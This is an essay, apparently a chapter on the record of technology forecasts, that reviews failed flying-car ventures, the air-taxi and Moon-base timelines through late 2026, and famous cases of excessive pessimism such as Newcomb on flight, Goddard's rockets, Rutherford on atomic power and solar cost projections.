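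Taylor built six Aerocars in all. The first ones sold for $25,000, according to the Experimental Aircraft Association's museum page *1949 Taylor Aerocar*. An aircraft manufacturer agreed to mass-produce the Aerocar if Taylor could get 500 orders, about one year's output at two a day, but he got only about half that many. The Museum of Flight blames the Aerocar's failure on the burden of meeting the rules for both cars and aircraft. That must have raised the cost, but Taylor already had his certificate when he went looking for buyers, and he still found too few.

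### Moller's Skycar

Taylor's machine needed a runway, but Paul Moller's Skycar was supposed to take off vertically, fly at over 400 miles an hour and cost about as much as a luxury car. Moller, a Canadian-born engineer in California, had been working on hovering craft since the early 1960s and concentrated on the Skycar from about 1987.

Moller projected in investor newsletters that 10,000 Skycars would be sold by the end of 2002. In a 2003 complaint, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that his company had never sold one. After about 40 years of development, the company had a prototype that could hover about 15 feet above the ground. The SEC accused Moller of misleading more than 500 investors, who had paid about $5.1 million for shares. He settled the case for $50,000, according to AVweb's *Where's My Flying Car?*.

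FlightGlobal reported that Moller was aiming for certification within three years and that 100 customers had paid refundable deposits of $5,000. In June 2011 Moller International (2011) announced a demonstration flight for that October. By 2012 Moller was promoting new models that existed only as brochures, and he never delivered a Skycar.

### The power needed to hover

An aircraft hovers by pushing air downwards. The least power that this can take is:

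power = thrust^1.5 / √(2 × air density × rotor area)

The thrust has to equal the weight, which for a 2,000-kilogram craft is about 19,620 newtons. Air at sea level has a density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. With 10 square metres of rotor, about as much as would fit over a large car, the craft needs:

19,620^1.5 / √(2 × 1.225 × 10) ≈ 555,000 watts, or 555 kilowatts

A car of the same weight needs about 15 kilowatts to drive at a steady 100 kilometres an hour, so hovering takes about 37 times as much power. A real rotor wastes some of its power, so hovering would take 700 kilowatts or more in practice. The air beneath the craft would also reach about 200 kilometres an hour, which would be dangerous for anyone standing nearby.

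Larger rotors need less power because they produce the same thrust by moving more air more slowly. For a given amount of air, thrust is proportional to the air's speed, but the energy required is proportional to the square of the speed. Quadrupling the rotor area halves the power needed. A single rotor ten metres across, the size of a small helicopter's, would need only about 200 kilowatts but would be too wide for a road.

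Wings save more power, because a moving wing passes through far more air each second than a rotor can pull down from above. A reasonably good small aircraft gets ten times as much lift as drag, so it needs thrust equal to only a tenth of its weight. At 240 kilometres an hour, the 2,000-kilogram craft would then need about 130 kilowatts, which is less than a quarter of what it needs to hover and about the same as a car would need at that speed.

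Winged flying cars need little more energy than ordinary cars. The Aerocar, for example, carried 23.5 gallons of fuel and had a range of 300 miles, or about 13 miles per gallon, close to the average American car of the 1950s. But wings have to move fast to produce enough lift, so the owner had to drive to an airfield before each flight and from another one after it. This removes much of the advantage over owning a car and a plane.

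Most designers of electric air taxis use rotors to take off and wings to cruise. Uber's *Fast-Forwarding to a Future of On-Demand Urban Air Transportation* (2016), the plan that preceded its 2017 announcement, called for take-offs and landings of no more than a minute each. Two minutes of hovering at 555 kilowatts uses 18.5 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car needs to drive 100 kilometres. A battery can supply that once per trip, but it also has to power the cruise and keep a reserve, and batteries store far less energy per kilogram than petrol.

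### The other obstacles

Uber listed eleven barriers in 2016. Two of them, weak batteries and inefficient aircraft, concern energy. Most of the others would also apply to a privately owned flying car.

Cities have few places to land, which Uber called the greatest operational barrier. People who live near a landing site also have to put up with the noise. Uber's target was half the loudness of a medium-sized truck driving past a house, and helicopters are much louder than that.

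Flying also takes more skill than driving. In the United States, a commercial pilot on this kind of service needs 500 hours in command of an aircraft to fly by sight, and 1,200 hours to fly by instruments in cloud. Private owners can qualify with as few as 40 hours of training, but then they have to stay on the ground in poor visibility, so commuters would still need a car.

Private flying is also more dangerous than driving. In America it has about one fatal accident for every 100,000 hours flown. At 130 miles an hour that is one for every 13 million miles, around six times the rate for road traffic. Professional pilots do better, but Uber found that even small commuter and charter flights had twice the death rate of private cars per passenger-mile. It wanted air taxis to be twice as safe as driving, so their death rate would have to be a quarter of the rate for those flights.

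Uber estimated that a small plane or helicopter costs about 20 times as much as a car of similar size, weight and complexity, largely because so few people buy one. Manufacturers worldwide made only about 1,000 civil helicopters a year. Uber expected more passengers to lead to more production, which would lower prices and attract still more passengers. The experts of 1926 made the same argument, and Taylor relied on it when he planned to build two Aerocars a day.

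Cars did go through that cycle, but they were useful from the start. In 1927 Henry Ford recalled that his Model T "ran before there were good roads to run on". A flying car isn't much use to a commuter without landing sites near both home and work, and people have little reason to build those while so few people use flying cars.

### Was it regulation?

J. Storrs Hall, whose forecasts of computer hardware were discussed earlier, argues in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that flying cars were well within reach and that society hindered their development. He makes two main arguments.

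The first is about energy. Energy use per American grew for generations, until the 1970s. Hall compared the predictions of mid-century science fiction writers with what happened and found that the technologies that failed to arrive were mostly those that needed a lot of energy. Computers and communications, which needed little, did well. He blames the end of growth in energy use largely on a culture that came to see using energy as wrong, and he thinks abundant nuclear power would have made many more things possible.

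His second argument is about regulation and lawsuits. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Hall attributes much of this collapse to courts that held manufacturers responsible for accidents in planes they had sold decades before. Firms had to add insurance costs to the price of each new aircraft, and they had good reason to keep making approved designs instead of trying new ones.

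The energy argument doesn't fit the dates well. Convair and Taylor failed in the 1940s and 1950s, when fuel was cheap and energy use was still rising quickly. An Aerocar cost $25,000, which at about 35 cents a gallon would have bought enough fuel to fly it about 900,000 miles. Energy is a more serious obstacle for a vehicle like the Skycar, but the difficulty there is fitting enough power into a small, light machine, which a cheaper national energy supply wouldn't solve.

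Liability explains more of the decline, but not all of it. In 1994 Congress protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Production then recovered somewhat, but never reached a quarter of its 1978 level. A recession, higher fuel prices and a large supply of good used planes had also hurt sales.

If American rules were the main cause, we might expect flying cars to have spread in some country with looser rules, and they haven't. Hall has a decent answer, because a manufacturer can't easily ignore the big regulators. Uber estimated that the American and European agencies together oversee about 80% of the world's aviation activity. But the Aerocar's regulators worried mostly that its wings might not be strong enough, and customers would probably have had the same concern. I think Hall's account better explains why small planes stopped improving after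 1980 than why so few people wanted a flying car in 1956.

### Air taxis in late 2026

In October 2016 Uber thought its air taxi network was achievable "in the coming decade" if regulators, designers and cities worked together. Reporters shortened this to a forecast of flying commuters within ten years, as in the Reuters article *Uber sees flying commuters in 10 years* (Sage, 2016). Six months later Uber set a more precise target of full operations by 2023 and named Dallas and Dubai as its first partner cities. In December 2020 it handed its air taxi division to Joby Aviation, a Californian company that was building the aircraft.

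Even the looser ten-year date has now passed. In November 2026, Joby and its rival Archer Aviation both postponed their first American passenger flights to 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). Both companies aimed to start in 2024 when they announced plans to go public in 2021. Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* (2026) reported that Joby still expected to carry paying passengers in 2026.

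Joby has finished three of the five stages of Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification. By 30 October it had done 83% of its work on the fourth stage and the FAA had done 78% of its own, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* (2026). FAA pilots will train on the aircraft in the first half of 2027 before they begin their own test flights. Joby has given no date for full certification, which it needs before it can start routine service, but it may carry some passengers earlier under a government trial programme.

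Archer is further behind. Its Midnight aircraft can now make demonstration flights in Los Angeles, but only from a runway. As of November, no pilot had switched it from vertical flight to flight on its wings. Ryan reports that the company hopes to do this by the end of the year. Archer's chief executive plans to be the first passenger in 2027.

Joby already sells flights through Blade, a business it bought that flies people mainly in conventional helicopters. Joby took in $55 million in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from Blade, which carried about 44,000 passengers in those three months. That is at most $1,250 per passenger. Some people will clearly pay to fly over traffic, but at that price they are a small group.

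China moved faster on certification. In October 2023 its regulator approved EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric craft that flies without a pilot, and in March 2025 it licensed two operators to sell short sightseeing flights rather than commuter trips. The craft has no wings, and its range is about 30 kilometres, as expected from the hover formula.

| Promise | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
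| Moller: 10,000 Skycars sold | End of 2002 | None delivered |
| Dubai's transport authority: passengers in EHang craft | July 2017 | No service started |
| Uber: full-scale air taxi operations | 2023 | Gave up the division in 2020 |
| Volocopter, a German company: flights at the Paris Olympics | Summer 2024 | No certificate in time; insolvent that December |
| Joby: first passenger service | 2024 | 2027 in the United States, on its latest plan |
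| Archer: first passenger service | 2024 | 2027, on its latest plan |

Early in 2026, Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive* (2026) reported that Joby also planned to begin in Dubai that year. Its American date has slipped by about three years in the nearly six years since 2021, so the first flight has been getting closer. The company had 17 aircraft in production this autumn, more than Taylor or Moller ever did.

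### Would an air taxi count?

If air taxis carry enough people, they will fulfil Uber's forecast, though late. They won't fulfil Ford's, because passengers don't own or fly the aircraft and can't drive it home from the landing site. Brooks expects no true flying car to be on sale before 2036. By his definition, it must be able to go anywhere a car can, and someone without a pilot's licence must be able to take it on a 100-mile trip after a few hours of training, without a flight plan.

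Some machines on sale meet part of that description. The American company Pivotal has sold the Helix, a single-seat electric aircraft that takes off vertically, since 2024, with prices starting at $190,000. The law treats it as an ultralight, so buyers don't need a licence but can't fly it over towns or at night. In 2022 Slovakia certified the AirCar, which unfolds its wings and takes off from a runway. Its owner needs a pilot's licence, as an Aerocar owner did in 1956.

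Automation could remove the need for that licence. EHang's passengers already fly without a pilot, and Asianet Newsable reports that another Joby aircraft crossed the United States this year in what the company called the first fully autonomous flight of its kind. Owners then wouldn't need hundreds of hours of practice, but they would still need a few hundred thousand dollars, somewhere to land, and neighbours who tolerate the noise.

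## Bases on the Moon

The US Army drew up one of the first dated plans for a Moon base, which twelve people were to occupy by November 1966. Nobody has built a base yet, and nobody has stood on the Moon since December 1972. Unlike a flying car, which needs thousands of buyers, a Moon base needs only one government that will pay for it over many years. So far, governments have either refused to fund a base or stopped paying early.

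The table lists the main plans in order. Only the RAND panel's date comes from people who were asked what would happen rather than what they wanted to build.

| Plan | Target | Crew | Estimated cost | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Horizon, US Army, 1959 | November 1966 | 12 | $6 billion | Never funded |
| RAND's space panel, 1964 | Even chance by 1984 or earlier | 10 | None given | No base |
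| Space Task Group, 1969 | 1980 in its fastest option, 1983 in a slower one | Not fixed | $8 to $10 billion a year for the fastest option, including a Mars landing | President Nixon approved only a space shuttle |
| Space Exploration Initiative, 1989 | Early 2000s | 4 at first | About $500 billion over 20 to 30 years, including Mars | Congress refused most of the money |
| Vision for Space Exploration, 2004 | Landing by 2020, permanent base by 2024 | 4 | About $230 billion over two decades | President Obama cancelled it in 2010 |
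| Artemis, 2019 | Landing in 2024, now 2028; permanent presence from 2032 | 4 on each flight | $20 billion over seven years for the base | Under way |

### The Army's base for 1966

The US Air Force had started planning even earlier. According to The Space Review, one of its working groups proposed a "Manned Lunar-Based Intelligence System" in December 1957, with a first flight in 1967. A month later, a general argued to an audience in Washington that the Air Force needed a base on the Moon.

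The U.S. Army published Project Horizon in June 1959. Wernher von Braun's rocket team wrote much of it, and the Army's *SMDC History* calls its plans for crew rotation, transport and supplies quite detailed. Under the timetable in *Horizon*, an online summary, cargo would start landing in January 1965, two men would follow in April, and a crew of 12 would be in place by November 1966.

The plan called for 61 Saturn I and 88 Saturn II launches by the end of 1966, to land 245 tons of cargo, and another 64 launches in 1967, according to the National Space Society. Forty of the rockets would have flown by the end of 1964, leaving 109 for the next two years, or about one launch a week. NASA actually launched only 32 Saturn rockets of all types between 1961 and 1975.

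The cost estimate was also far too low. The Army expected to spend $6 billion over eight and a half years. Apollo cost about $24 billion, according to The Space Review, and put twelve men on the Moon for at most three days each. Project Horizon would therefore almost certainly have missed its date even if the government had funded it. The Army never got to try, because von Braun's team moved to NASA in 1960.

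### Apollo landed on time

In December 1960, a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers told him that landing people on the Moon would cost at least $26 billion, on top of the cost of earlier flights, and could not happen until after 1975. Eisenhower wasn't interested. Five months later, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a landing before the end of the decade, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed in July 1969. The advisers' cost estimate was roughly right, but their date was at least six years too late.

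NASA got the money it needed for this. Its share of federal spending rose from under 0.5% in 1960 to 4.4% in 1966, but was already falling before the Moon landing. It was 1.9% in 1970, dropped below 1% in 1975 and is about 0.35% today. Adjusted for inflation, NASA now spends a little under half of what it spent in 1966. Its share has fallen much further because other federal spending has grown.

Nixon set up the Space Task Group in February 1969, under Vice President Spiro Agnew, to plan what should follow Apollo. Its report that September offered three options. The most ambitious included a space station in 1976, a lunar base in 1980 and people on Mars in 1983. It would have required at least twice NASA's budget at the time.

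Nixon turned it down partly because the Vietnam War and domestic programmes were already straining the budget, and he wanted to control inflation. The United States had also beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, which was the main reason Congress had paid for Apollo. Public support was weak too. In a Gallup poll that summer, 53% opposed paying for a Mars landing and 39% supported it. In 1970 Nixon said that space had to compete with other national priorities, and NASA cancelled the last three planned Moon landings. It had already decided in 1968 to stop building Saturn V rockets, which a base would have needed for supplies.

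Engineers could probably have built some sort of base in the 1980s if Apollo's level of funding had continued for another decade, though nobody can say whether they would have met the 1980 date. The missed date shows that the Space Task Group was wrong about what the country would pay for, but it is almost no evidence of how hard a base is to build.

### The programmes of 1989 and 2004

President George H. W. Bush marked the twentieth anniversary of the landing by proposing that Americans go back to the Moon, "this time, back to stay", and then on to Mars. After a 90-day study, NASA proposed a programme that would cost around $500 billion. Congress had little interest in paying that as the Cold War ended. *International Manned Lunar Base* (Smith, Gurshtein and Mendell, 1991) suggested that countries build a Moon base together to begin the new century, but by then the American programme was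 already close to ending.

His son, George W. Bush, tried again after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew. He ordered NASA to retire the shuttle, build new rockets and land on the Moon by 2020. This time NASA did start building the rockets, and in 2006 it added plans for a polar base that crews would occupy permanently by 2024. A 2009 review found that the programme needed about $3 billion a year more than it was getting, and the Obama administration cancelled it.

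According to CBS News' *NASA unveils ambitious $20 billion plan to build moon base*, the Planetary Society estimates that NASA will have spent about $107 billion in today's money on returning to the Moon by the end of 2026. Apollo cost well over $200 billion in today's money. NASA has spent perhaps half as much without a landing, partly because each new president changed the destination or the rocket.

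### Artemis and its moving date

In 2019 the first Trump administration told NASA to land on the Moon by 2024, four years earlier than NASA had planned. NASA later moved the date to 2025, then September 2026, then mid-2027, and finally back to 2028.

The 2024 and 2028 dates also suit the political calendar, since each is the last full year of a presidential term that Donald Trump was serving or hoped to serve. NASA's announcement of its current plans, reprinted in Clarksville Online's *NASA Announces New Initiatives* (2026), includes a promise to return to the Moon "before the end of President Trump's term". An engineer's estimate could fall in the same year by coincidence, but a date chosen to fit a presidential term is better read as a deadline than as a forecast.

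The programme has flown two missions. Artemis I went around the Moon without a crew in 2022. Artemis II left Florida on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts and flew past the Moon without landing. According to Világgazdaság's *Történelmi évet zárt az űripar* (2026), they travelled more than 400,000 kilometres from Earth, breaking the distance record set by Apollo 13, and returned safely.

Early in 2026, NASA changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test in Earth orbit, as Discover's *Major Changes to NASA's Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions* (2026) reported. In its October update, NASA (2026) still planned to fly that test in 2027, when a crew would dock with landers from both SpaceX and Blue Origin. Artemis IV would then land on the Moon in 2028. NASA can use either company's lander and is preparing two options for the rocket's upper stage, so one late supplier need not delay the whole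 program.

Neither lander is close to ready. SpaceX has to show that it can transfer fuel between spacecraft in orbit, which it hopes to test in early 2027, and it has to land without a crew by the end of that year. A Blue Origin New Glenn rocket exploded in a ground test in May, and Világgazdaság expects the next launch in January 2027 at the earliest. The astronomer Mike Reed called two landings in 2028 "pretty aggressive" in KSMU's *Astro Brief* (2026). In The Spokesman-Review's *NASA adds moon base and nuclear-powered Mars spacecraft to road map*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said of China, "They may be early, and recent history suggests we might be late."

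Past delays give a rough idea of how late the landing might be. Between March 2019 and December 2026, the target moved from the end of 2024 to the end of 2028, or about half a year for every year that passed. If it keeps slipping at that rate, the landing will happen in early 2031, a little over four years after December 2026 instead of two.

### NASA's plan for a base

In March 2026, Isaacman announced that NASA would spend $20 billion over seven years on a base near the lunar south pole. It paused its plans for a space station in lunar orbit so that it could reuse the parts on the surface. FOX 35 Orlando's *Life on the moon?* (2026) gives the three phases:

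| Phase | Years | Launches | Landings | Cargo landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | To 2029 | 25 | 21 | 4 tonnes |
| First infrastructure | 2029 to 2032 | 27 | 24 | 60 tonnes |
| Lasting human presence | From 2032 | 29 | 26 | 150 tonnes |

NASA now plans to land a total of 214 tonnes of cargo, about as much as the 222 tonnes (245 American tons) the Army planned to land in 1959 under Project Horizon. NASA's plan uses roughly half as many launches.

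It isn't clear when the base would count as permanent. ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026) gives 2032 for a permanent human presence. Lori Glaze, then NASA's head of exploration, gave the mid-2030s for a long-term presence, according to MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year*. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, puts the arrival of quarters for long stays "sometime in the 2030s". Someone grading the plan in 2035 could reach different verdicts depending on which version they use.

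In November NASA chose eight companies to compete for cargo deliveries worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and confirmed that it would build a nuclear-powered rover from spare Mars rover parts and launch it in late 2028. But the first base mission has already been delayed. In May NASA scheduled it for autumn 2026 at the earliest, using a Blue Origin lander that launches on the New Glenn rocket, which is grounded.

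### The Chinese-led station

Fan and Li (2026), in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*, reported from a Beijing symposium in October that China plans to land two astronauts from a crew of three. According to Wall (2026), in *China lays out plans to land astronauts on the moon 'before 2030'*, the new crew capsule would fly without people in 2027, the lander would touch down empty in 2028, and both craft would be used to rehearse the whole mission in 2029.

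The last step has two possible deadlines. Officials say "before 2030", but a slide from the symposium, posted online, says before the end of 2030. A landing in June 2030 would meet only the second deadline. China has not yet flown the Long March 10 rocket that the mission needs, and City News Service's *China plans 2-astronaut lunar landing before 2030* (2026) says the timetable "remains a target".

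China also leads the International Lunar Research Station, a planned base near the south pole. According to *China's Lunar Research Station* (2026), the partners aim to complete a basic version by 2035 and a larger one in the 2040s. Seventeen countries and international organisations had joined by April 2025. Russia is responsible for much of the power supply and has promised a power station by 2036. Space Daily's *Russia has committed to a joint lunar power station with China* (2026) notes that Russia's only attempted Moon landing since 1976 ended in a crash in 2023.

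Some reports have made these plans sound much closer. The headline of Xataka's *China y Rusia tienen un plan extremadamente ambicioso* says that China and Russia will build a nuclear power station on the Moon in 2028. According to the article, a robotic mission would begin preparing for the base that year, and the station and its reactor should be finished in 2035.

### What a base still needs

No astronaut has ever stayed on another world for long, a habitat designer says in *The race to establish the first Moon base is on* (O'Callaghan, 2026). The main obstacles have been known for decades. Project Horizon's designers already planned to power their base with nuclear reactors and bury the living quarters.

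**Transport.** A Falcon 9 rocket takes cargo to low Earth orbit for roughly $4,000 per kilogram. Landing on the Moon from there requires a further change in speed of about 5.9 kilometres per second. With a hydrogen engine, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometres per second, the rocket equation gives:

starting mass / landed mass = e^(5.9 / 4.4) ≈ 3.8

Each kilogram that lands therefore needs nearly four kilograms in orbit, and much of what lands is the lander itself. Launching those four kilograms costs only about $16,000, but the American company Astrobotic has advertised delivery to the surface at $1.2 million per kilogram. Most of the price comes from building a few landers and using each one once. NASA's $20 billion for the 64 tonnes due by 2032 is about $310,000 per kilogram, including the cost of making the cargo, so its plan depends on much cheaper landers.

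Sending crews costs even more. An Artemis launch costs $2 billion to $4 billion, according to Inverse's *Artemis 2028 Moon Landing Is On Track* (2026). Two launches a year would cost more than NASA plans to spend annually on the base, which is one reason the agency wants to switch to commercial rockets.

**Power.** Night lasts about two weeks on most of the Moon. NASA has been developing a 40-kilowatt reactor, and a battery that supplied that much power for one night would need to store about 14,000 kilowatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, it would weigh 70 tonnes, more than all the cargo NASA plans to land by 2032. Some ridges near the south pole get sunlight for most of the year, so a small base there could operate with less storage.

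**Radiation and dust.** China's Chang'e 4 lander measured a radiation dose of about 1.4 millisieverts a day on the surface. An unshielded astronaut would reach NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in about 14 months, so crews on long stays would need a thick layer of soil over their quarters. Lunar dust is sharp because no wind or water has worn it smooth. It scratched visors, clogged joints and damaged seals on the Apollo missions, although those crews spent only days on the surface.

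None of this looks impossible, but no crew has tested the solutions together for months at a time. Even if a government paid for everything on schedule, the base could take years longer than planned.

### Does a plan count as a forecast?

All five government plans in the table missed their first date or lost their funding before then. If we count these plans as forecasts, their hit rate is zero, or one in six with Apollo included. Judging space engineers by that rate would be mostly unfair.

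An agency that publishes a plan is asking for money, so its date is roughly a claim that it could do the work by, say, 1980 if it were funded. If nobody pays, the claim is never tested. *A Program of Astronomy Research on the Moon and Its Logistics Implications*, by Freeman, Moore and Schilling at RAND, made a claim of this kind. It took a long-term plan for a lunar base as given and calculated that astronomers could add an observatory in the 1970s and 1980s without overloading the base's supply flights. The supply calculation may well have been right.

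If we exclude the unfunded plans, very few are left to score. Congress funded Apollo, and NASA met the deadline. Artemis is a mixed case, because NASA got steady money for its rocket and capsule, but in the 2021 budget Congress gave it only about a quarter of what it had requested for landers. One success and one partly funded miss are too few to estimate a hit rate. The unfunded plans are still evidence of how often governments carry out the space programmes they announce, and that poor record is a fair warning.

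The RAND date should count as a miss, because Gordon and Helmer asked their panel when a base would exist, which meant judging politics as well as rockets. The experts answered while NASA's share of federal spending was climbing towards its peak, and may have assumed that it would stay high. Missing an even-chance date is not a serious error in itself, but the panels' usual ratio implies a 90% chance of a base by 2000 at the latest, and there is still none in 2026.

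Anyone forecasting a Moon base today should therefore estimate separately how long the work would take with steady funding and how likely the funding is to last. NASA's plan for 2032 will need continued support after Trump's term ends in January 2029. The programmes of 1989 and 2004 both ended under the next president. But Artemis has already continued through two changes of president, and China's progress gives Congress a reason to keep funding the work that it did not have in 1970.

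## Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Most of the missed dates so far were too early, but forecasters have also been too pessimistic. Well-informed people have called something impossible or very distant shortly before someone did it. Enthusiasts often cite these cases against anyone who doubts a predicted date.

### Powered flight, 1903

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, wrote two popular articles about flying machines. One of them, *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), predicted that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect".

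His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. He concluded that the smallest machine would be the first to fly, and that carrying a man would require a new metal or a new force.

Simon Newcomb repeated the argument in The Independent on 22 October 1903 and later included the article in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He added that only speed holds an aeroplane up, so a pilot who slowed down to land would fall. He thought it as certain as any physical fact that nobody could build a practical machine for long flights from known materials and forces.

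Newcomb's scaling law is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine twice as large can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. He knew that faster wings lift more, but he pictured a flat wing ten feet square carrying a man at up to a few hundred feet per second. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had curved wings with five times that area and flew at about 45 feet per second. A pilot could land at that speed, and the brothers had already landed gliders hundreds of times.

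Orville Wright flew for 12 seconds on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after Newcomb's article in The Independent. Newcomb had limited his claim to the knowledge of his time, and allowed that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel might change the answer. The Wrights built their aircraft from wood, cloth and wire, and powered it with a small petrol engine.

The New York Times was even more pessimistic. On 7 October 1903, a piloted flying machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on launch. Two days later, the newspaper called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco" in an editorial. According to IFLScience, it argued that birds had needed countless generations to evolve flight, so engineers could hardly expect to match them quickly with worse materials. It suggested that success might take one to ten million years. However, engineers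 work toward a goal, which evolution does not, and they can change a bad wing by the next day.

Langley crashed again in December, and the Times advised him to stop wasting his time and money. The Wrights flew a week later (Futility Closet, *Pie in the Sky*, 2011). The Times was right about Langley's machine, which didn't fly until Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later, and then only "barely," according to Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*.

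Wilbur Wright had been too pessimistic as well. He later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

Newcomb's reputation made his mistake last longer. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, many Americans refused to believe early reports of the Wrights' flights partly because he had argued that flying was impossible. In 1911, two years after his death, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his verdict against him.

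### Goddard's rockets, 1920

The American physicist Robert Goddard suggested in a Smithsonian paper that a rocket could carry flash powder to the Moon, where astronomers on Earth would see it explode. In an editorial on 13 January 1920, the New York Times accepted that his rocket might reach the top of the atmosphere, but argued that it could not work beyond that because a vacuum contains nothing to push against. The newspaper added that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

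A rocket throws gas backwards, and the gas pushes it forwards with equal force, so it doesn't need air to push against. A one-tonne rocket that throws out one kilogram of gas at 2,000 metres per second gains about two metres per second. Goddard had already measured this push in a vacuum chamber and published the results in the same paper.

In 1920, a New York Times editorial dismissed Robert Goddard's idea that a rocket could work in the vacuum of space. Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and a German V-2 reached space in 1944. The Times printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

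### Atomic energy, 1933

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence from his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei the year before by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy), far more than the half a million that a proton carried. But at best about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the experiment used about three million times as much energy as it released.

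The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in London, read a newspaper report of the speech the next day. By his own account, it annoyed him, and he thought of a way round the problem while crossing a street. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it as it repels a proton. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more without a beam. After about 80 doublings, such a reaction would split half a kilogram of uranium.

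Leo Szilard applied for patents on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, but he did not know which element would sustain one. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium. Enrico Fermi's team, which included Szilard, ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago four years later.

Rutherford was right about proton beams, which nobody uses as a source of power. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford took the possibility of atomic power more seriously in private than in public, and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it.

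### Solar power since 2010

Energy modellers were also too pessimistic. Way, Ives and colleagues found in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) that most models had underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. CleanTechnica's *Just The Facts* (2022) reports the study's figures for solar power between 2010 and 2020, based on more than 2,900 projections. The last column applies each rate for ten years.

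| | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Fastest projection | No more than 6% | At least 54 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

By 2020, solar cost about a quarter of what the average projection implied. The 2,900 projections, which CleanTechnica describes as experts' predictions, came from a small number of computer models that researchers ran many times with different assumptions. They therefore represent far fewer independent opinions.

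Naam found in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (2020) that solar prices were less than half of what he had forecast in 2011, even though his forecast was among the most optimistic at the time. They were less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency had forecast in 2010.

Many models included a minimum cost for solar or a limit on how fast people could install it. Extending the past trend would have given better forecasts. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper a year, and in 2015 Farmer and Lafond forecast that this would probably continue, though with a wide margin of error. Ten years at that rate would have brought the cost down to 35 on the table's scale. This comparison is rough because panels are only part of the cost of a solar installation.

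The models have since improved. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) calls their past projections "very poor" but finds that they now agree much better with past trends. The paper compares its own forecast with about 570 scenarios from 13 models. In 85% of the scenarios, solar costs in 2040 were still above the paper's median forecast, largely because the modellers had started from outdated costs. Several scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. But the cost comparison is with another forecast, so nobody yet knows which is closer. *The future arrived early* (2025), in the trade publication pv magazine, also reported that solar panels and batteries were still getting cheaper faster than projected.

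Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar falls to about $8 by 2050. They also calculate that at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then.

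### Three doubtful quotations

Lists of mistaken sceptics often include people who never made the predictions attributed to them. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of it. The story may come from a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., said that IBM had expected five orders from a sales tour for one new model and got eighteen.

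There is no evidence that Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, made the remark attributed to him, that "everything that can be invented has been invented". The line appeared as a joke in the British magazine Punch at about that time. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, was marvelling at the number of inventions, and expected more, when he wrote in 1843 that the pace of invention seemed to point to a time "when human improvement must end".

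Ken Olsen, who co-founded the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, probably did say in 1977 that nobody had any reason to have a computer at home. He later explained that he had meant a central computer that controlled things like the lights and heating. He had an ordinary computer at home himself.

### Clarke's two explanations

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke, who got about half of his own clear predictions right, gave two explanations for excessive pessimism. A failure of nerve, which he blamed for Newcomb's mistake, happens when forecasters have all the relevant facts but won't accept what follows from them. A failure of imagination, which he blamed for Rutherford's, happens when they reason well from the known facts but don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

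Rutherford fits Clarke's description well. He was right about every reaction he knew of, and nobody in 1933 knew that uranium could split. Szilard didn't know either, but he worked out what kind of reaction would solve the problem and then looked for one.

Newcomb is harder to classify. He allowed for undiscovered materials and forces but wrongly thought that flight needed them. His mistake resembles a failure of nerve, but he also seems to have overlooked some of the facts, such as that gliders had landed safely.

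Neither explanation fits the editorial about Goddard. Its author simply misunderstood a law of motion that Isaac Newton had published in 1687.

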